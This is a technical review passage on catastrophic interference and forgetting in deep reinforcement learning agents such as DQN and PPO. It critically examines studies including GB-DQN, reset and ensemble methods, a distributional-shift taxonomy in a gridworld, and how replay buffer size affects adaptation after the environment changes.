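Gradient alignment does not show whether an agent plays worse after an update. Liu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, measured this directly by estimating how much return the agent's preferred actions had lost after an update. They summarised a run by averaging the worst 10% of these losses. The estimates require many simulated episodes, so the method suits only small problems. The experiments used Cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and a two-room maze.

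Agents with more interference earned less reward, learned more slowly and were less stable. Updates to the last layer interfered much more than updates to the inner layers. The refresh rate of the target network mattered more than the sizes of the buffer, batch or network, but its effect depended on the problem. Target networks increased interference in Cart-pole and reduced it in the maze.

In the maze, they also trained agents for 10,000 steps in one room and 70,000 in the other, then returned them to the first. A DQN with the RMSProp optimiser never recovered its best route. One with the Adam optimiser relearned the route more slowly than an agent starting from scratch, which is the opposite of the "savings" that French describes.

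In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested the easier-to-compute measure described earlier, the rise in squared TD error after an update. They averaged it over a sample of stored transitions and counted an update only if the average error rose. They changed DQN only by keeping the rule for choosing actions fixed between refreshes, which removed one source of shifting data. They trained 360 agents with a target network and 360 without, varying the sizes of the buffer and hidden layers and the time between refreshes. For each agent, they compared interference with degradation, meaning how far its performance fell below its earlier best.

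With target networks, the two were strongly correlated. Without them, many agents performed so badly that they had little knowledge for training to damage, so the measure was uninformative. Larger hidden layers tended to increase interference, which is further evidence that extra capacity does not solve the problem. Target networks reduced interference in both test problems, including Cart-pole, where the 2020 study had found the opposite. The two studies used different measures and slightly different algorithms, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

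The correlation does not show that interference causes the falls, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for exploration or the contents of the buffer. Their "online-aware" training provides stronger evidence because it manipulates interference. At each step, the algorithm makes several trial updates to a copy of the network, then moves the real weights partway towards the copy's. This favours weights from which later updates help one another.

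In Cart-pole and Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, online-aware agents without target networks had less interference, smaller drops in performance and higher returns than ordinary agents without them. Using batches 10 to 40 times larger did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come simply from seeing more data. With target networks, the gain was clear in Cart-pole but slight in Acrobot. Averaging the runs hid sudden collapses in individual runs.

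### Protecting part of the network

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the parts of a task automatically. Their method groups states into clusters during training and gives each cluster its own output layer. The clusters still share the lower layers, so while one output layer trains, a penalty keeps the others' outputs close to their earlier values. Even in Cart-pole, with three clusters, training on one generally increased the loss on the other two.

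The benefit was largest when the buffer was too small to mix old and new experience. On a version of Cart-pole with a maximum score of 500, the best average return during training was as follows:

| Buffer size (transitions) | DQN | Clustered DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188.4 | 489.3 |
| 100 | 421.5 | 498.5 |
| 50,000 | 497.7 | 500.0 |

The last row understates the difference because a best score doesn't reflect later collapses, and DQN's performance collapsed after fast initial learning even with the large buffer. The gains on Atari were less uniform. With a buffer of a million transitions, the best score rose from 80.9 to 97.4 in Breakout but fell from 9.7 to 7.5 in Fishing Derby.

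*Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) also clusters inputs, but uses the clusters to change the direction of each weight update. When a layer trains on one cluster, the method removes the part of the update that would change the layer's output for the centres of the other clusters.

The A/B example shows why this can work. The features of A are $(1,1,0)$ and those of B are $(1,0,1)$. Removing from A's features the part that points along B's leaves

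$$(1,1,0) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1,0,1) = (\tfrac{1}{2},\,1,\,-\tfrac{1}{2}),$$

whose dot product with B's features is zero. Updates along this direction can lower the value of A from 4 to 0 without moving B from 4. They end at the weights $(2/3, -2/3, 10/3)$, the solution that joint training found, although the agent has not revisited B. In a deep network the protection is only partial. It covers the centre of a cluster and not every state in it, and the inputs to a layer shift as the layers below it learn.

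Ma and colleagues applied the method to simulated robots, using it in the network that chooses actions rather than in a Q-network. With three random seeds, it improved average returns over DreamerV3, a strong existing agent, by about 9% on 19 tasks with camera images and by about 12.6% on 18 tasks with direct measurements of the robot's state. Their motivating example is a robot that forgets how to stand while it learns to walk, but higher returns do not establish how much of the earlier skill survived.

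### Superposition and the choice of data

Shi and colleagues (2026) offer an account of when features come to overlap. The trap described earlier is an example of superposition, which means storing more features than a network has dimensions. The overlap persists there because the agent's own data never push it to separate the features.

Shi and colleagues tested this with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy directly. In a task with three features, they limited the shared representation to two dimensions. All 100 agents that initially leaned towards the better option ended up preferring it, but only 4 of the 100 that initially leaned away from it did. With 64 dimensions, every agent preferred the better option wherever it started. Increasing capacity solved this problem, but it did little for Rainbow on Atari.

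Another of their experiments is relevant to the doubt about the Memento agent. In a task with four stages, they temporarily let some agents start from every stage, then returned them to ordinary starts. Final returns improved in all 20 paired comparisons, even when the researchers froze the layers that produced the shared features. Better access to later states can therefore help an agent without a second set of weights. The same approach improved success in 11 of 12 comparisons on DoorKey, a maze in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door. Shi and colleagues caution that their gains on such public tasks do not show that superposition was the cause.

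### Why a drop after a change needs a control

Zhang and colleagues also tracked one DQN on Cart-pole with a buffer of only 100 transitions. Its performance began to oscillate at about step 118,000, and again near steps 143,000 and 175,000, as the measured interference rose. The pole's physics never changed, but if the researchers had altered gravity at step 118,000, the drop in performance would have looked like an effect of that change.

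The learning curve after a change therefore combines the effect of the new rules with interference that might have occurred anyway. New rules usually send the agent to different states, which can cause interference even if the correct values stay the same. The control run described earlier has to last as long as the run with the change. An experiment should also show individual runs, since an average can hide the collapses.

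## Gravity, mass and force changed during training

In *GB-DQN* (December 2025), Chang-Hwan Lee and Chanseung Lee changed the physics of three simulated tasks several times during training. They attribute the drops in performance to overwriting, which they say forces a DQN to relearn each regime from scratch. To address this, they freeze the network at each change and train an additional network to correct it.

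Acrobot (the jointed arm) and MountainCar both give −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal. Gymnasium's *Acrobot* stops an episode after 500 steps and sets −100 as the threshold for a good return, while MountainCar stops after 200 steps. In the third task, Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. Gymnasium's *Hopper* gives 1 point for each step the robot stays upright, adds a reward for forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort. An episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, and the threshold is 3,800. The robot's three joints accept any torque within a range, so Lee and Lee gave the DQN seven fixed combinations of torques as its actions.

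| | Acrobot | MountainCar | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 600 | 600 | 500 |
| First change | 150: gravity | 150: gravity | 100: gravity |
| Second change | 250: mass | 250: engine force | 200: mass |
| Third change | 350: both | 350: both | 300: both, and friction |
| Original physics return | 450 | 450 | 400 |

The Acrobot network had two hidden layers of 128 units and a replay buffer of 50,000 transitions. The Hopper network had two hidden layers of 256 units and a buffer of 200,000. Both networks trained once every four steps. The paper does not give the sizes of the physical changes, so it is hard to judge how much of a drop in performance any agent could have avoided.

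Lee and Lee ran each method five times per task. Besides GB-DQN and an ordinary DQN, they tested an ensemble that averages several Q-value estimates, a DQN that restarts its network after a change, and a "sliding-window" DQN that keeps only the most recent 5,000 transitions in Acrobot and 50,000 in Hopper.

### Adding a network after each change

GB-DQN responds to a change in the environment with an adapted form of gradient boosting, a technique that builds a predictor by adding models one at a time and fitting each to the errors left by the sum of the previous ones.

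1. Freeze the current predictor, $Q_{\text{old}}$.
2. For each sampled transition $i$, compute the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s'_i,a')$ and the residual $\rho_i = y_i - Q_{\text{old}}(s_i,a_i)$. The residual is the TD error that the old predictor makes under the new rules.
3. Train a new network $h$ to output these residuals.
4. Use the sum $Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + w\,h$ from then on, with the weight

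$$w = \frac{A}{B}, \qquad A = \sum_i \rho_i\,h_i, \qquad B = \sum_i h_i^2.$$

Multiplying $h$ by this weight brings it as close as possible to the residuals. Suppose two transitions have residuals 3 and −1, and the new network outputs 1 and 0. Then $A = 3$, $B = 1$ and the weight is 3. The sum has no error on the first transition and still has an error of −1 on the second, so the total squared error falls from 10 to 1.

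Lee and Lee prove that the squared error falls by $A^2/B$, which is 9 in this example, unless $A$ is zero. Their experiments also used a shrinkage factor of 0.1. If that factor multiplies $A/B$, as is usual in boosting, the weight is 0.3 and the squared error falls only from 10 to 8.29.

The proof treats the targets as constants, but bootstrapping makes them change when the predictor changes. Suppose the first transition starts from a state with only one action and ends the episode, and the second transition leads into that state. Two more transitions with residuals of 0 also lead there, and the new network outputs 0 on both. Adding the network raises the value of the state by 3, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the targets of the three transitions that lead there rise by 2.7. Their errors become 1.7, 2.7 and 2.7, and the correction raises the total squared error from 10 to 17.47.

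The correction is right despite the rise, since the first value is now correct and the others have not yet caught up. Because of the rise, however, the theorem does not show a fall in the Bellman error, which is measured against targets recomputed from the updated predictor. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, which adapts boosted decision trees to the same setting, describes the general difficulty that standard boosting software assumes a fixed dataset with fixed labels, while in reinforcement learning both the visited states and the rewards shift during training.

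Another theorem assumes that every added network lowers the Bellman error and concludes that the error goes to zero as the number of networks grows. This does not follow, because the error could keep falling without ever going below 1, as in the sequence 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on. A later theorem, on convergence after a change, relies on the same argument. The experiments are also far from this limit, since Lee and Lee added three networks per run, one at each change except the return to the original physics.

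Three networks may be very few, because the published algorithm computes its targets from the frozen predictor alone, without the network in training. In a chain where state E leads to D, D leads to A, and A gives a reward of 4, the values of A, D and E are 4, 3.6 and 3.24 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward at A drops to 0, the residual at A is −4, but the residual at D is still zero because the frozen predictor still gives A a value of 4. Even a new network that fits the residuals perfectly therefore corrects only A. Correcting D takes a second network, and correcting E takes a third. An ordinary DQN does not have this limit, because its target network is repeatedly updated with the corrections.

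The algorithm also has the agent act on the frozen predictor until the new network finishes training, so the agent could not recover in the meantime. The experiments used epsilon-greedy agents, whereas the published algorithm chooses actions with probabilities that depend on their Q-values. These agents may also have used the new network earlier than the algorithm specifies, but the paper does not explain how.

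### The returns and how far apart they are

| Method | Acrobot | MountainCar | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −154.82 ± 85.56 | −176.33 ± 9.38 | 19.90 ± 40.01 |
| Ensemble | −166.32 ± 97.39 | −200.00 ± 19.20 | 18.14 ± 36.10 |
| Resets | −264.58 ± 130.77 | −193.20 ± 7.46 | 16.32 ± 32.59 |
| Sliding window | −149.59 ± 85.72 | −182.21 ± 13.27 | 17.10 ± 38.67 |
| GB-DQN | −140.16 ± 88.52 | −173.65 ± 17.54 | 20.24 ± 32.64 |

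GB-DQN has the best average on all three tasks. Lee and Lee describe the drops and recoveries only in words and learning curves, and give no recovery times. On Acrobot, they report that the ordinary DQN fell sharply after every change and recovered slowly, while GB-DQN fell less and settled sooner. On MountainCar, the DQN's performance degraded most when gravity and engine force changed together, which they attribute to the precise timing the climb requires. On Hopper, they report that GB-DQN dropped less and recovered more steadily, especially after the combined change.

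Boosting cannot explain a smaller drop at the first change, because GB-DQN adds its new network only after the physics has changed and is a single network like the others until then. Either the agent had already learned something different, perhaps because it samples its buffer differently, or it recovered so quickly that the averaged curve shows a shallower dip.

The gaps between the averages are also small compared with the spreads. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across the five runs, chance alone would typically separate the Acrobot averages of GB-DQN and DQN by about 55 points (the standard error of the difference), but the actual gap is 14.7. Reliably detecting a gap of this size would take about 550 runs of each method. On MountainCar the gap is 2.7 points and the standard error is about 9. Lee and Lee also say that GB-DQN has lower variance, but its spread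 is larger than DQN's on Acrobot and almost twice as large on MountainCar.

The clearest results in the table are negative. On MountainCar, resets score 17 points below the plain DQN and the ensemble 24 points below, and both gaps are more than twice the standard error.

The ensemble's table entry for MountainCar contains a mistake. It gives an average return of −200.00 with a spread of 19.20, but Gym's 200-step limit means that no return can be lower than −200, so every run must have scored −200 and the spread must be zero. The paper's text does report zero variance.

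The Hopper results show very little about adaptation, because none of the agents learned to hop. A return of 20, against a threshold of 3,800, suggests the robot fell over after about 20 steps. If that was typical, a run of 500 episodes lasted only about 10,000 steps. Training began after 5,000 steps, which would have been around episode 250, so two of the four changes would have happened before the network's first update. Exploration was meant to decline over 100,000 steps, so the agent would still have been choosing about 90% of its actions at random at the end of the run.

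By the same estimate, a window of 50,000 transitions would never have discarded anything, so the sliding-window DQN would have been identical to the ordinary DQN. The 2.8-point difference between their averages would then be due to chance, and it is eight times GB-DQN's lead over DQN.

### Advantages other than boosting

On Acrobot, GB-DQN differed from the ordinary DQN in its replay sampling as well as its extra networks. All the methods replayed transitions with large TD errors more often, but only GB-DQN also favoured recent transitions, which alone could speed up recovery after a change. Lee and Lee maintain that recency cannot account for the improvement, but they did not test an ordinary DQN with the same sampling rule, which would settle the question.

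The sampling rule may not favour recent data as strongly as intended. It adds a score for TD error to a score for recency, and Lee and Lee argue that the sum behaves like the product of the two. For example, an old transition might have a TD error of 4 and a recency score near 0, while a new one has 1 for both. If the scores were multiplied, the agent would almost never replay the old transition. With equal weights, however, the sum gives the old transition a priority of 2 and the new one a priority of 1, so the agent replays the old one twice as often. Such cases arise as soon as the predictor has adapted, because transitions from the old rules then produce large errors.

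GB-DQN also receives the times of the changes. The paper describes adding a network when the agent detects drift, but the experiments used no detector. Lee and Lee added networks at the scheduled episodes and did not add one when the original physics returned, so the method also relied on information about the type of change. They list automatic detection as future work. The plain DQN, the ensemble and the sliding-window DQN did not use the schedule.

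Frequent changes would be a problem even with perfect detection. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), the body mass of simulated robots changes every ten episodes, following a noisy wave. A method that adds a network at each change would have 50 extra networks after 500 episodes. Only one of them trains at a time, as Lee and Lee point out, but the agent needs the outputs of all of them whenever it chooses an action.

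### Why resets did badly

The resets in these experiments come from work on a different problem. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that fit their earliest experience so closely that they learn poorly from anything later. In an extreme test, they trained an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 transitions, then let it continue normally, and it had not recovered after almost a million further steps. In another test, an agent that had trained too often on its data performed badly, but a fresh network learned quickly when given the failed agent's buffer, so the data was good enough to learn from.

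They therefore proposed resetting some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. Performance collapsed briefly after each reset, then often rose above its earlier level. Periodically emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance.

Those tasks had fixed rules, so the data in the buffer stayed accurate. When the physics change, a fresh network that trains on the old buffer mainly relearns the old Q-values. If the agent discards the buffer, it starts again with almost no data. Lee and Lee write that resets throw away all earlier knowledge, but they do not say whether their reset agent kept its buffer.

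Nikishin and colleagues found that the benefit of resets also grows with the number of updates per step. With four updates per step, resets improved an Atari agent by over 40%, and with 32 they more than doubled the score of SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions. On one running task, the SAC agent recovered its earlier performance within a few thousand steps of a reset. At 32 updates per step, 3,000 steps include 96,000 updates. An agent that trains once every four steps, as in *GB-DQN*, would need 384,000 steps to make as many, but an Acrobot run lasts at most 300,000. Judging by its average return, the reset agent on Acrobot made only about 6,600 updates between changes.

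*Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) also reports that plain resets can fail when updates are infrequent, and in tasks that need a lot of exploration, such as MountainCar. On Acrobot, the share of random actions fell to 5% within 20,000 steps, about when the first change came, and the paper mentions no restart of exploration after a reset. If the same held on MountainCar, a network with random weights would have had to discover the swing up the opposite slope with almost no random actions.

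Störck and colleagues reset their DQNs at fixed intervals, regardless of when the environment changed, and raised $\epsilon$ each time to restart exploration. The resets increased the average return from 98.9 to 213.8 in a pole-balancing task with a weakening motor, and from −280.6 to 1.8 in the lander with two pads. They made no difference on MountainCar with a weakening engine, where the average was −187.3 with and without resets, and they lowered the return from 0.7 to 0.4 in a task of choosing between two boxes. The gains could come from the renewed exploration as much as from the fresh weights, since the experiment changed both together. The poor results in *GB-DQN* are therefore evidence against only one way of resetting, with few updates and probably little exploration.

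### What an ensemble can and cannot correct

Lee and Lee took their ensemble from *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), which was also about learning in fixed Atari games. That network has ten sets of outputs, called heads. Each head learned to play well, but their strategies differed clearly, which gave the agent more diverse experience than random actions would. Choosing actions by a vote of the heads often did better than following any single head. The votes also indicated uncertainty, since the heads tended to choose the same action at critical moments and different actions at less important ones.

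Averaging across an ensemble removes errors that differ between members, but not errors they all share. When the physics changes, every member has learned under the old rules, so they are all wrong in a similar way. Lee and Lee explain the ensemble's weak results this way, and their argument is sound for the moment of the change. However, it does not explain why the ensemble should do worse than a single DQN, which has the same outdated data, and they did not measure how closely the members agreed.

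Kim and colleagues combine ensembles and resets by training several complete agents and restarting them one after another, so that experienced agents are always available. Each agent proposes an action, and the method samples one, with higher probability for those with higher Q-values. These Q-values come from the agent that was restarted longest ago, because it has trained the most. On tasks with fixed rules, the method avoided the performance collapses that follow a reset and outperformed both the base algorithm and plain resets, even with few updates per step.

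This safeguard would become a weakness if the physics changed. The agent that restarted longest ago has the most training under the old physics, so its Q-values would favour outdated actions over those proposed by a newly restarted agent that had seen only the new physics. The method would adapt fully only after the older agents had also restarted.

### Frozen weights and old behaviour

GB-DQN leaves its old networks unchanged when it adds a new one, but the agent acts on the sum of all their outputs, and a new network can change that sum in any state. The agent can therefore lose what it learned earlier, although Lee and Lee infer from the unchanged networks that it keeps it.

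The example of states A and B, in which the reward at A fell from 4 to 0, shows how. We can freeze the original weights $(2,2,2)$ and add a second linear network with the same features, $(1,1,0)$ for A and $(1,0,1)$ for B, and weights of zero. Its target at A is the residual, −4. Training on A alone changes its weights to $(-2,-2,0)$, so it outputs −4 at A and −2 at B. The sum of the two networks is 0 at A and 2 at B, the same values as when we overwrote the original weights. The agent again abandons "go" at B for "stay", which is worth 3. If we scale the new network's output by a shrinkage factor of 0.1, the sum is 3.8 at B, close to the original 4, but 3.6 at A, far from the new reward of 0.

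A second neural network would have its own random starting weights, so its effect on B would not be exactly the same. It would still generalise from the states it trains on to others. Removing the extra networks undoes the damage by restoring the original predictions exactly, whereas a DQN whose weights have been overwritten can't be restored this way.

GB-DQN did not use this option in the experiments. When the original physics returned at episode 450, the sum still included the corrections for changed gravity, changed mass or force, and both together. Lee and Lee mention reweighting the networks for reversible changes as future work. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes an agent that stores a separate specialist for each kind of physics. The agent is not told when the physics changes, so it has to recognise from its own observations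 which physics applies and which specialist to bring back.

The researchers could have tested forgetting directly when the original physics was restored. On Acrobot and MountainCar, they could have compared the returns just before episode 150 with those just after episode 450 and timed the recovery. The tables give a single number per task and method, labelled as the final return, although the text describes it as an average across all regimes. Either way, the number includes the relearning after episode 450, so it measures how well the agents adapted but doesn't show how much they forgot.

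## Transition, reward and observation changes compared in one gridworld

Every change in the *GB-DQN* experiments altered the physics, so the results cannot show whether a DQN copes better with some kinds of change than with others. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared five kinds of change in a 30 by 30 gridworld, where an agent moves towards a goal and sees only the cells around it. Training lasted 400 episodes. At episode 250 the researchers changed one part of the problem and let the agent continue learning. They ran each condition five times, with DQN, A2C and PPO.

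A2C and PPO are on-policy, so they train on experience from the agent's current policy and then discard it. DQN is off-policy and also trains on older experience from its replay buffer.

### The five changes

Wibowo and colleagues divide an agent's interaction with its environment into five mechanisms: where an episode starts, what the agent observes, how the program turns its predictions into an action, how the environment moves to its next state, and what reward follows. Only a change in one of these mechanisms counts as a shift. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent sees something different at every step, but there is no shift unless the rule changes. There is also no shift when an agent reaches new situations because it has improved.

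The table gives DQN's success rate, the share of episodes in which it reached the goal, averaged over all 400 episodes.

| Part changed at episode 250 | Change | Mean success rate | Estimated loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.687 | |
| Action choice | Rounded (quantised) action values | 0.639 | 0.13 |
| Transitions | Different obstacle movement | 0.616 | 0.19 |
| Rewards | Rescaled rewards | 0.594 | 0.25 |
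| Start | New start positions | 0.522 | 0.44 |
| Observations | Shifted view | 0.479 | 0.55 |

An earlier version of the paper, which had only one run per condition, explains how some of these changes can work. One change shifts the agent's view by moving every visible cell a few places down and to the right, and cells that fall off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. With a shift of one cell, an obstacle directly above the agent appears directly to its right. The shifted view contains the same information, so in principle a new agent could learn the task from it.

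Rounding affects the agent's computation, not the environment. Small devices often store numbers at low precision to save memory and time, but this changes the agent's choice only if the rounding error is large compared with the gap between the best two Q-values. In the earlier version's example, the Q-values are −0.124 and −0.389 at full precision but −0.258 and 0.067 after rounding to 8 bits, which reverses the choice. The reversal comes from an arithmetic error. Each Q-value is a product plus a constant, and the calculation scales the product by 127 twice but the constant only once, so the constant has almost no effect. With matching scales, the rounded values are −0.123 and −0.390, and the choice stays the same.

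### From whole-run averages to losses after the change

The success rates in the table understate the damage because they include the 250 episodes before the change. If those episodes are the same in every condition, the whole gap comes from the remaining 150, and the drop in success rate over those 150 is the gap multiplied by 400/150. For the change in transitions, the gap is 0.687 − 0.616 = 0.071, so the drop is about 0.19.

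The conversion also multiplies chance differences by 2.67. The whole-run averages for rewards and transitions differ by only 0.022. If runs of one condition had a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.03. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence of a difference between the shifted view and the rounded values than between rewards and transitions.

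A loss of 0.55 means that the unchanged agent succeeded in at least 55% of its last 150 episodes, since a success rate cannot be negative. The agents with the shifted view succeeded in at most 45%, since the unchanged agent cannot have succeeded in more than 100%.

An average loss does not show how performance changed over time. A loss of 0.19 over 150 episodes could mean 28 failures in a row followed by complete recovery, or a permanent fall of 19 percentage points. The learning curves show that DQN recovered almost fully after the change in transitions. After the change in rewards, its success rate declined gradually and recovered only in part. However, the curves are moving averages over 50 episodes. If each point averages the preceding episodes, even a sudden drop would look like a 50-episode decline, so the curves alone cannot show how gradual a decline was.

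### Why a reward change could cause a slow decline

Another reason to expect a gradual decline after a reward change is that rewards are not part of the agent's observations. An agent with frozen weights would make the same choices and reach the goal just as often, so any fall in its success rate must come from the training that follows. A shifted view or a new start position, by contrast, can make the old policy fail in the first episode.

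The next step is interpretation, since the experiment did not isolate the mechanism. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, argue that outdated transitions can mislead an off-policy learner, and a DQN that replays old rewards beside new ones would revise its values unevenly. Suppose that moving left has a value of 8 in some state and moving right has a value of 7, and that the new rule halves all rewards. The correct values become 4 and 3.5, so left is still better. But the agent mostly moves left, so nearly all its new data concern that action. If a share $p$ of the stored data for moving left is old, training pulls its value towards

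$$8p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 4p,$$

which falls below 7 once $p$ is less than 0.75. The agent then switches to moving right, whose value is still based on the old rewards.

If the buffer keeps everything and each episode adds the same amount of data, 250 old episodes make up three quarters of the buffer after 83 new ones. The agent would therefore make its mistake about 83 episodes after the change, and mistakes in other states would come at other times. Trying the second action would also reveal its lower reward, so the agent could recover gradually. If the new rule had doubled the rewards instead, the value of moving left would have risen and the agent would have had no reason to switch. Running the experiment with both larger and smaller rewards would test this explanation.

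### Why the other changes could differ

Changing how the obstacles move may conflict little with the old values because the goal stays in the same place. The earlier version of the grid has ten obstacles. If the agent saw a 5 by 5 square of cells, each obstacle would be visible from at most 25 positions, so at least 650 of the 900 positions would have no obstacle in view. The old transitions would therefore still be accurate in most of the grid, and replaying them would preserve useful knowledge while the agent learned new detours. This too is an interpretation, and it would not hold if the obstacles blocked a narrow passage on every route.

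The agent's local view may explain why the loss is larger with new start positions, even though the grid and the goal stay the same. In the earlier version's layout, training episodes start at the bottom of the grid, and after the change they start on the right, in an area the agent has not visited. Open space looks the same everywhere to the agent, so it cannot choose "up" when it started at the bottom and "left" when it started on the right. The two tasks would then be incompatible, as in the pendulum experiment of Kessler and colleagues. In the earlier version, a frozen DQN never reached the goal from the new positions.

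A shifted view creates a similar conflict near obstacles and the goal. A goal that appears to the agent's right is on its right before the change, but may be above it afterwards.

### The same changes with PPO

The change in transitions was the worst of the five for PPO, but for DQN it was the mildest of the four that affected the environment or the observations. The difficulty of a change therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the environment. The difference may be partly because PPO discards its old experience. After a reward change, this keeps PPO from training on outdated rewards, but after the obstacles change, it also loses the many transitions that are still accurate.

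An earlier paper, *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022), also found an advantage for PPO when rewards change. In its experiments, the agent collects items for reward in a world without separate episodes. When the rewards shifted gradually, PPO recovered and DQN failed completely. PPO also recovered better after sudden changes. Steinparz and colleagues attribute DQN's failure mostly to its unsystematic exploration and its handling of the replay buffer. When they adjusted both using advance knowledge of the changepoints, DQN became much more stable. This is better evidence for these causes than the comparison with PPO, because the two algorithms differ in many ways.

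In that study, PPO failed completely when the researchers transformed the observations, until they added a curiosity bonus that rewards the agent for visiting places where its predictions of observations or rewards are wrong.

### Measuring the drop and the recovery

To describe a whole curve, Wibowo and colleagues propose measures that compare a window of performance before the change, $W_{\text{pre}}$, with a window after it, $W_{\text{post}}$. The earlier version defines them as follows:

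- **Immediate impact** is the mean of $W_{\text{pre}}$ minus the first value after the change.
- **Worst drop** is the mean of $W_{\text{pre}}$ minus the lowest value in $W_{\text{post}}$.
- **Recovery time**, $T_{\text{rec}}$, is the number of episodes from the change until performance regains a chosen share of its earlier mean, counting only from the lowest point onwards. If this never happens, $T_{\text{rec}}$ equals the length of the window.
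- **Recovery quality**, $\Gamma$, is the mean of $W_{\text{post}}$ divided by the mean of $W_{\text{pre}}$.

The current version summarises adaptation in a "shift adaptation score". The earlier one used a combined score called adaptation efficiency,

$$A = \frac{\Gamma}{1 + T_{\text{rec}}/|W_{\text{post}}|},$$

where $|W_{\text{post}}|$ is the length of the window. It illustrates the score with a single DQN run of 450 episodes that had changes at episodes 150 and 300. The windows covered 15 episodes before each change and 105 after it, and recovery meant regaining 90% of the earlier mean reward.

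| Measure | Change at 150 | Change at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate impact | 0.120 | 0.193 |
| Worst drop | 0.920 | 0.993 |
| Recovery time | 76 | 105 |
| Recovery quality | 0.391 | 0.073 |
| Adaptation efficiency | 0.227 | 0.037 |

For the change at 150, the recovery time is 76/105 = 0.724 of the window, so the score is 0.391/1.724 = 0.227. For the change at 300, the recovery time equals the whole window of 105 episodes, so the score is 0.073/2 = 0.037. This recovery time is the largest value the formula allows, although the paper describes it as a longer recovery. The average reward was only 7% of the earlier level, so the agent had almost certainly not recovered, and the reported average recovery time of 90.5 episodes is too low.

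In both cases the immediate impact is small and the worst drop is large. Either most of the damage came from later training, or the performance values were moving averages, which would show a sudden drop only gradually. In a 50-episode average, a fall from 1 to 0 lowers the value by just 0.02 in the first episode.

The combined score is very sensitive near the recovery threshold. An agent that falls to 91% of its earlier level and stays there counts as recovering immediately and scores about 0.90, while one that stays at 89% never recovers and scores 0.445. Slow recovery also counts twice, because it lengthens the recovery time and lowers the average in the window.

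Dividing by the earlier mean makes sense only for positive scores. On MountainCar, a fall in return from −120 to −180 would give a recovery quality of 1.5, which looks like an improvement. After a reward change, the ratio can mislead even with positive scores, because halving all rewards halves the ratio for an agent whose behaviour has not changed. The success rate avoids both problems.

### How far the ranking holds

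The experiment used one small grid and one size of change for each part, so its ranking applies to those particular changes. In the earlier version, rounding the network's internal activations to low precision, such as 3 or 4 bits, made DQN collapse immediately, and it did not regain its earlier performance. In the current version, rounding action values causes the smallest performance loss. The earlier transition change moved the goal as well as the obstacles, and success fluctuated sharply instead of recovering almost fully as it does in the current version.

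The earlier reward change was also of a different kind, because it penalised the agent for arriving after a deadline, for example 26 steps. The agent could not observe how many steps had passed. DQN performed well until the change and then collapsed. After the change, two situations that looked identical to the agent could have different correct values depending on the time, which would not happen if the rewards were simply rescaled.

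A fairer comparison would test several sizes of each change and include the two controls described earlier, new agents trained only in each changed grid and a final test under the original rules. Duan and colleagues tested several sizes of change to friction and joint damping in a simulated running robot, using SAC with five rules for sampling old transitions. One rule ranked last at half the standard change and second at twice the standard change.

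## The replay buffer after a change: outdated data and lost data

After a change, a small replay buffer discards outdated transitions sooner than a large one, so the network corrects the affected values sooner. But a first-in-first-out buffer discards the oldest transitions whether or not the change affected them, so a small buffer also loses the correct data that kept other values accurate.

### How long old data hold a value up

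Suppose again that the reward at state A falls from 4 to 0. As the earlier calculation showed, the best fit to a mixture of old and new transitions is 4 times the share of old ones. If the buffer holds $N$ transitions from A and $k$ of them are new, the best-fitting value is therefore

$$q = 4\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right).$$

With the buffer sizes of the sliding-window and ordinary DQNs on Acrobot in *GB-DQN*, the best fit would fall as follows if every stored transition came from this one state:

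| New steps since the change | Buffer of 5,000 | Buffer of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 12,500 | 0 | 3 |
| 25,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 |

If another action in this state is worth 3, the agent switches to it after about 1,250 steps with the small buffer and 12,500 with the large one.

The calculation assumes that the agent samples its buffer uniformly and that training always converges fully on whatever the buffer holds. A real network usually trails behind the best fit, so the delay is longer. Sampling in proportion to TD error changes the numbers in both directions. After 5,000 steps with the large buffer, the few new transitions have the larger errors, and the best fit is 3.0 instead of 3.6. After 45,000 steps the few remaining old transitions have the larger errors, and the fit is 1.0 instead of 0.4. (These figures leave out the correction that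 such methods often apply for uneven sampling.)

The formula also holds if the state makes up a constant share of the agent's experience. But agents tend to avoid a state that no longer gives reward, so its old data affect the fit for longer. Suppose the state's share drops from 10% of steps to 1%. After 25,000 new steps, the large buffer holds 2,500 old transitions from it and 250 new ones, so the best fit is 3.64 instead of 2.

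In the Acrobot runs, at most 50,000 new transitions arrived between changes, so the large buffer held outdated data until, or almost until, the next change. The short window's returns on Acrobot and MountainCar still differed little from those of the ordinary DQN, although discarding old data sooner could have given it a clear advantage. Perhaps the physics changed too little for outdated data to matter much, or the loss of older data cancelled the gain.

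### Discarding at random

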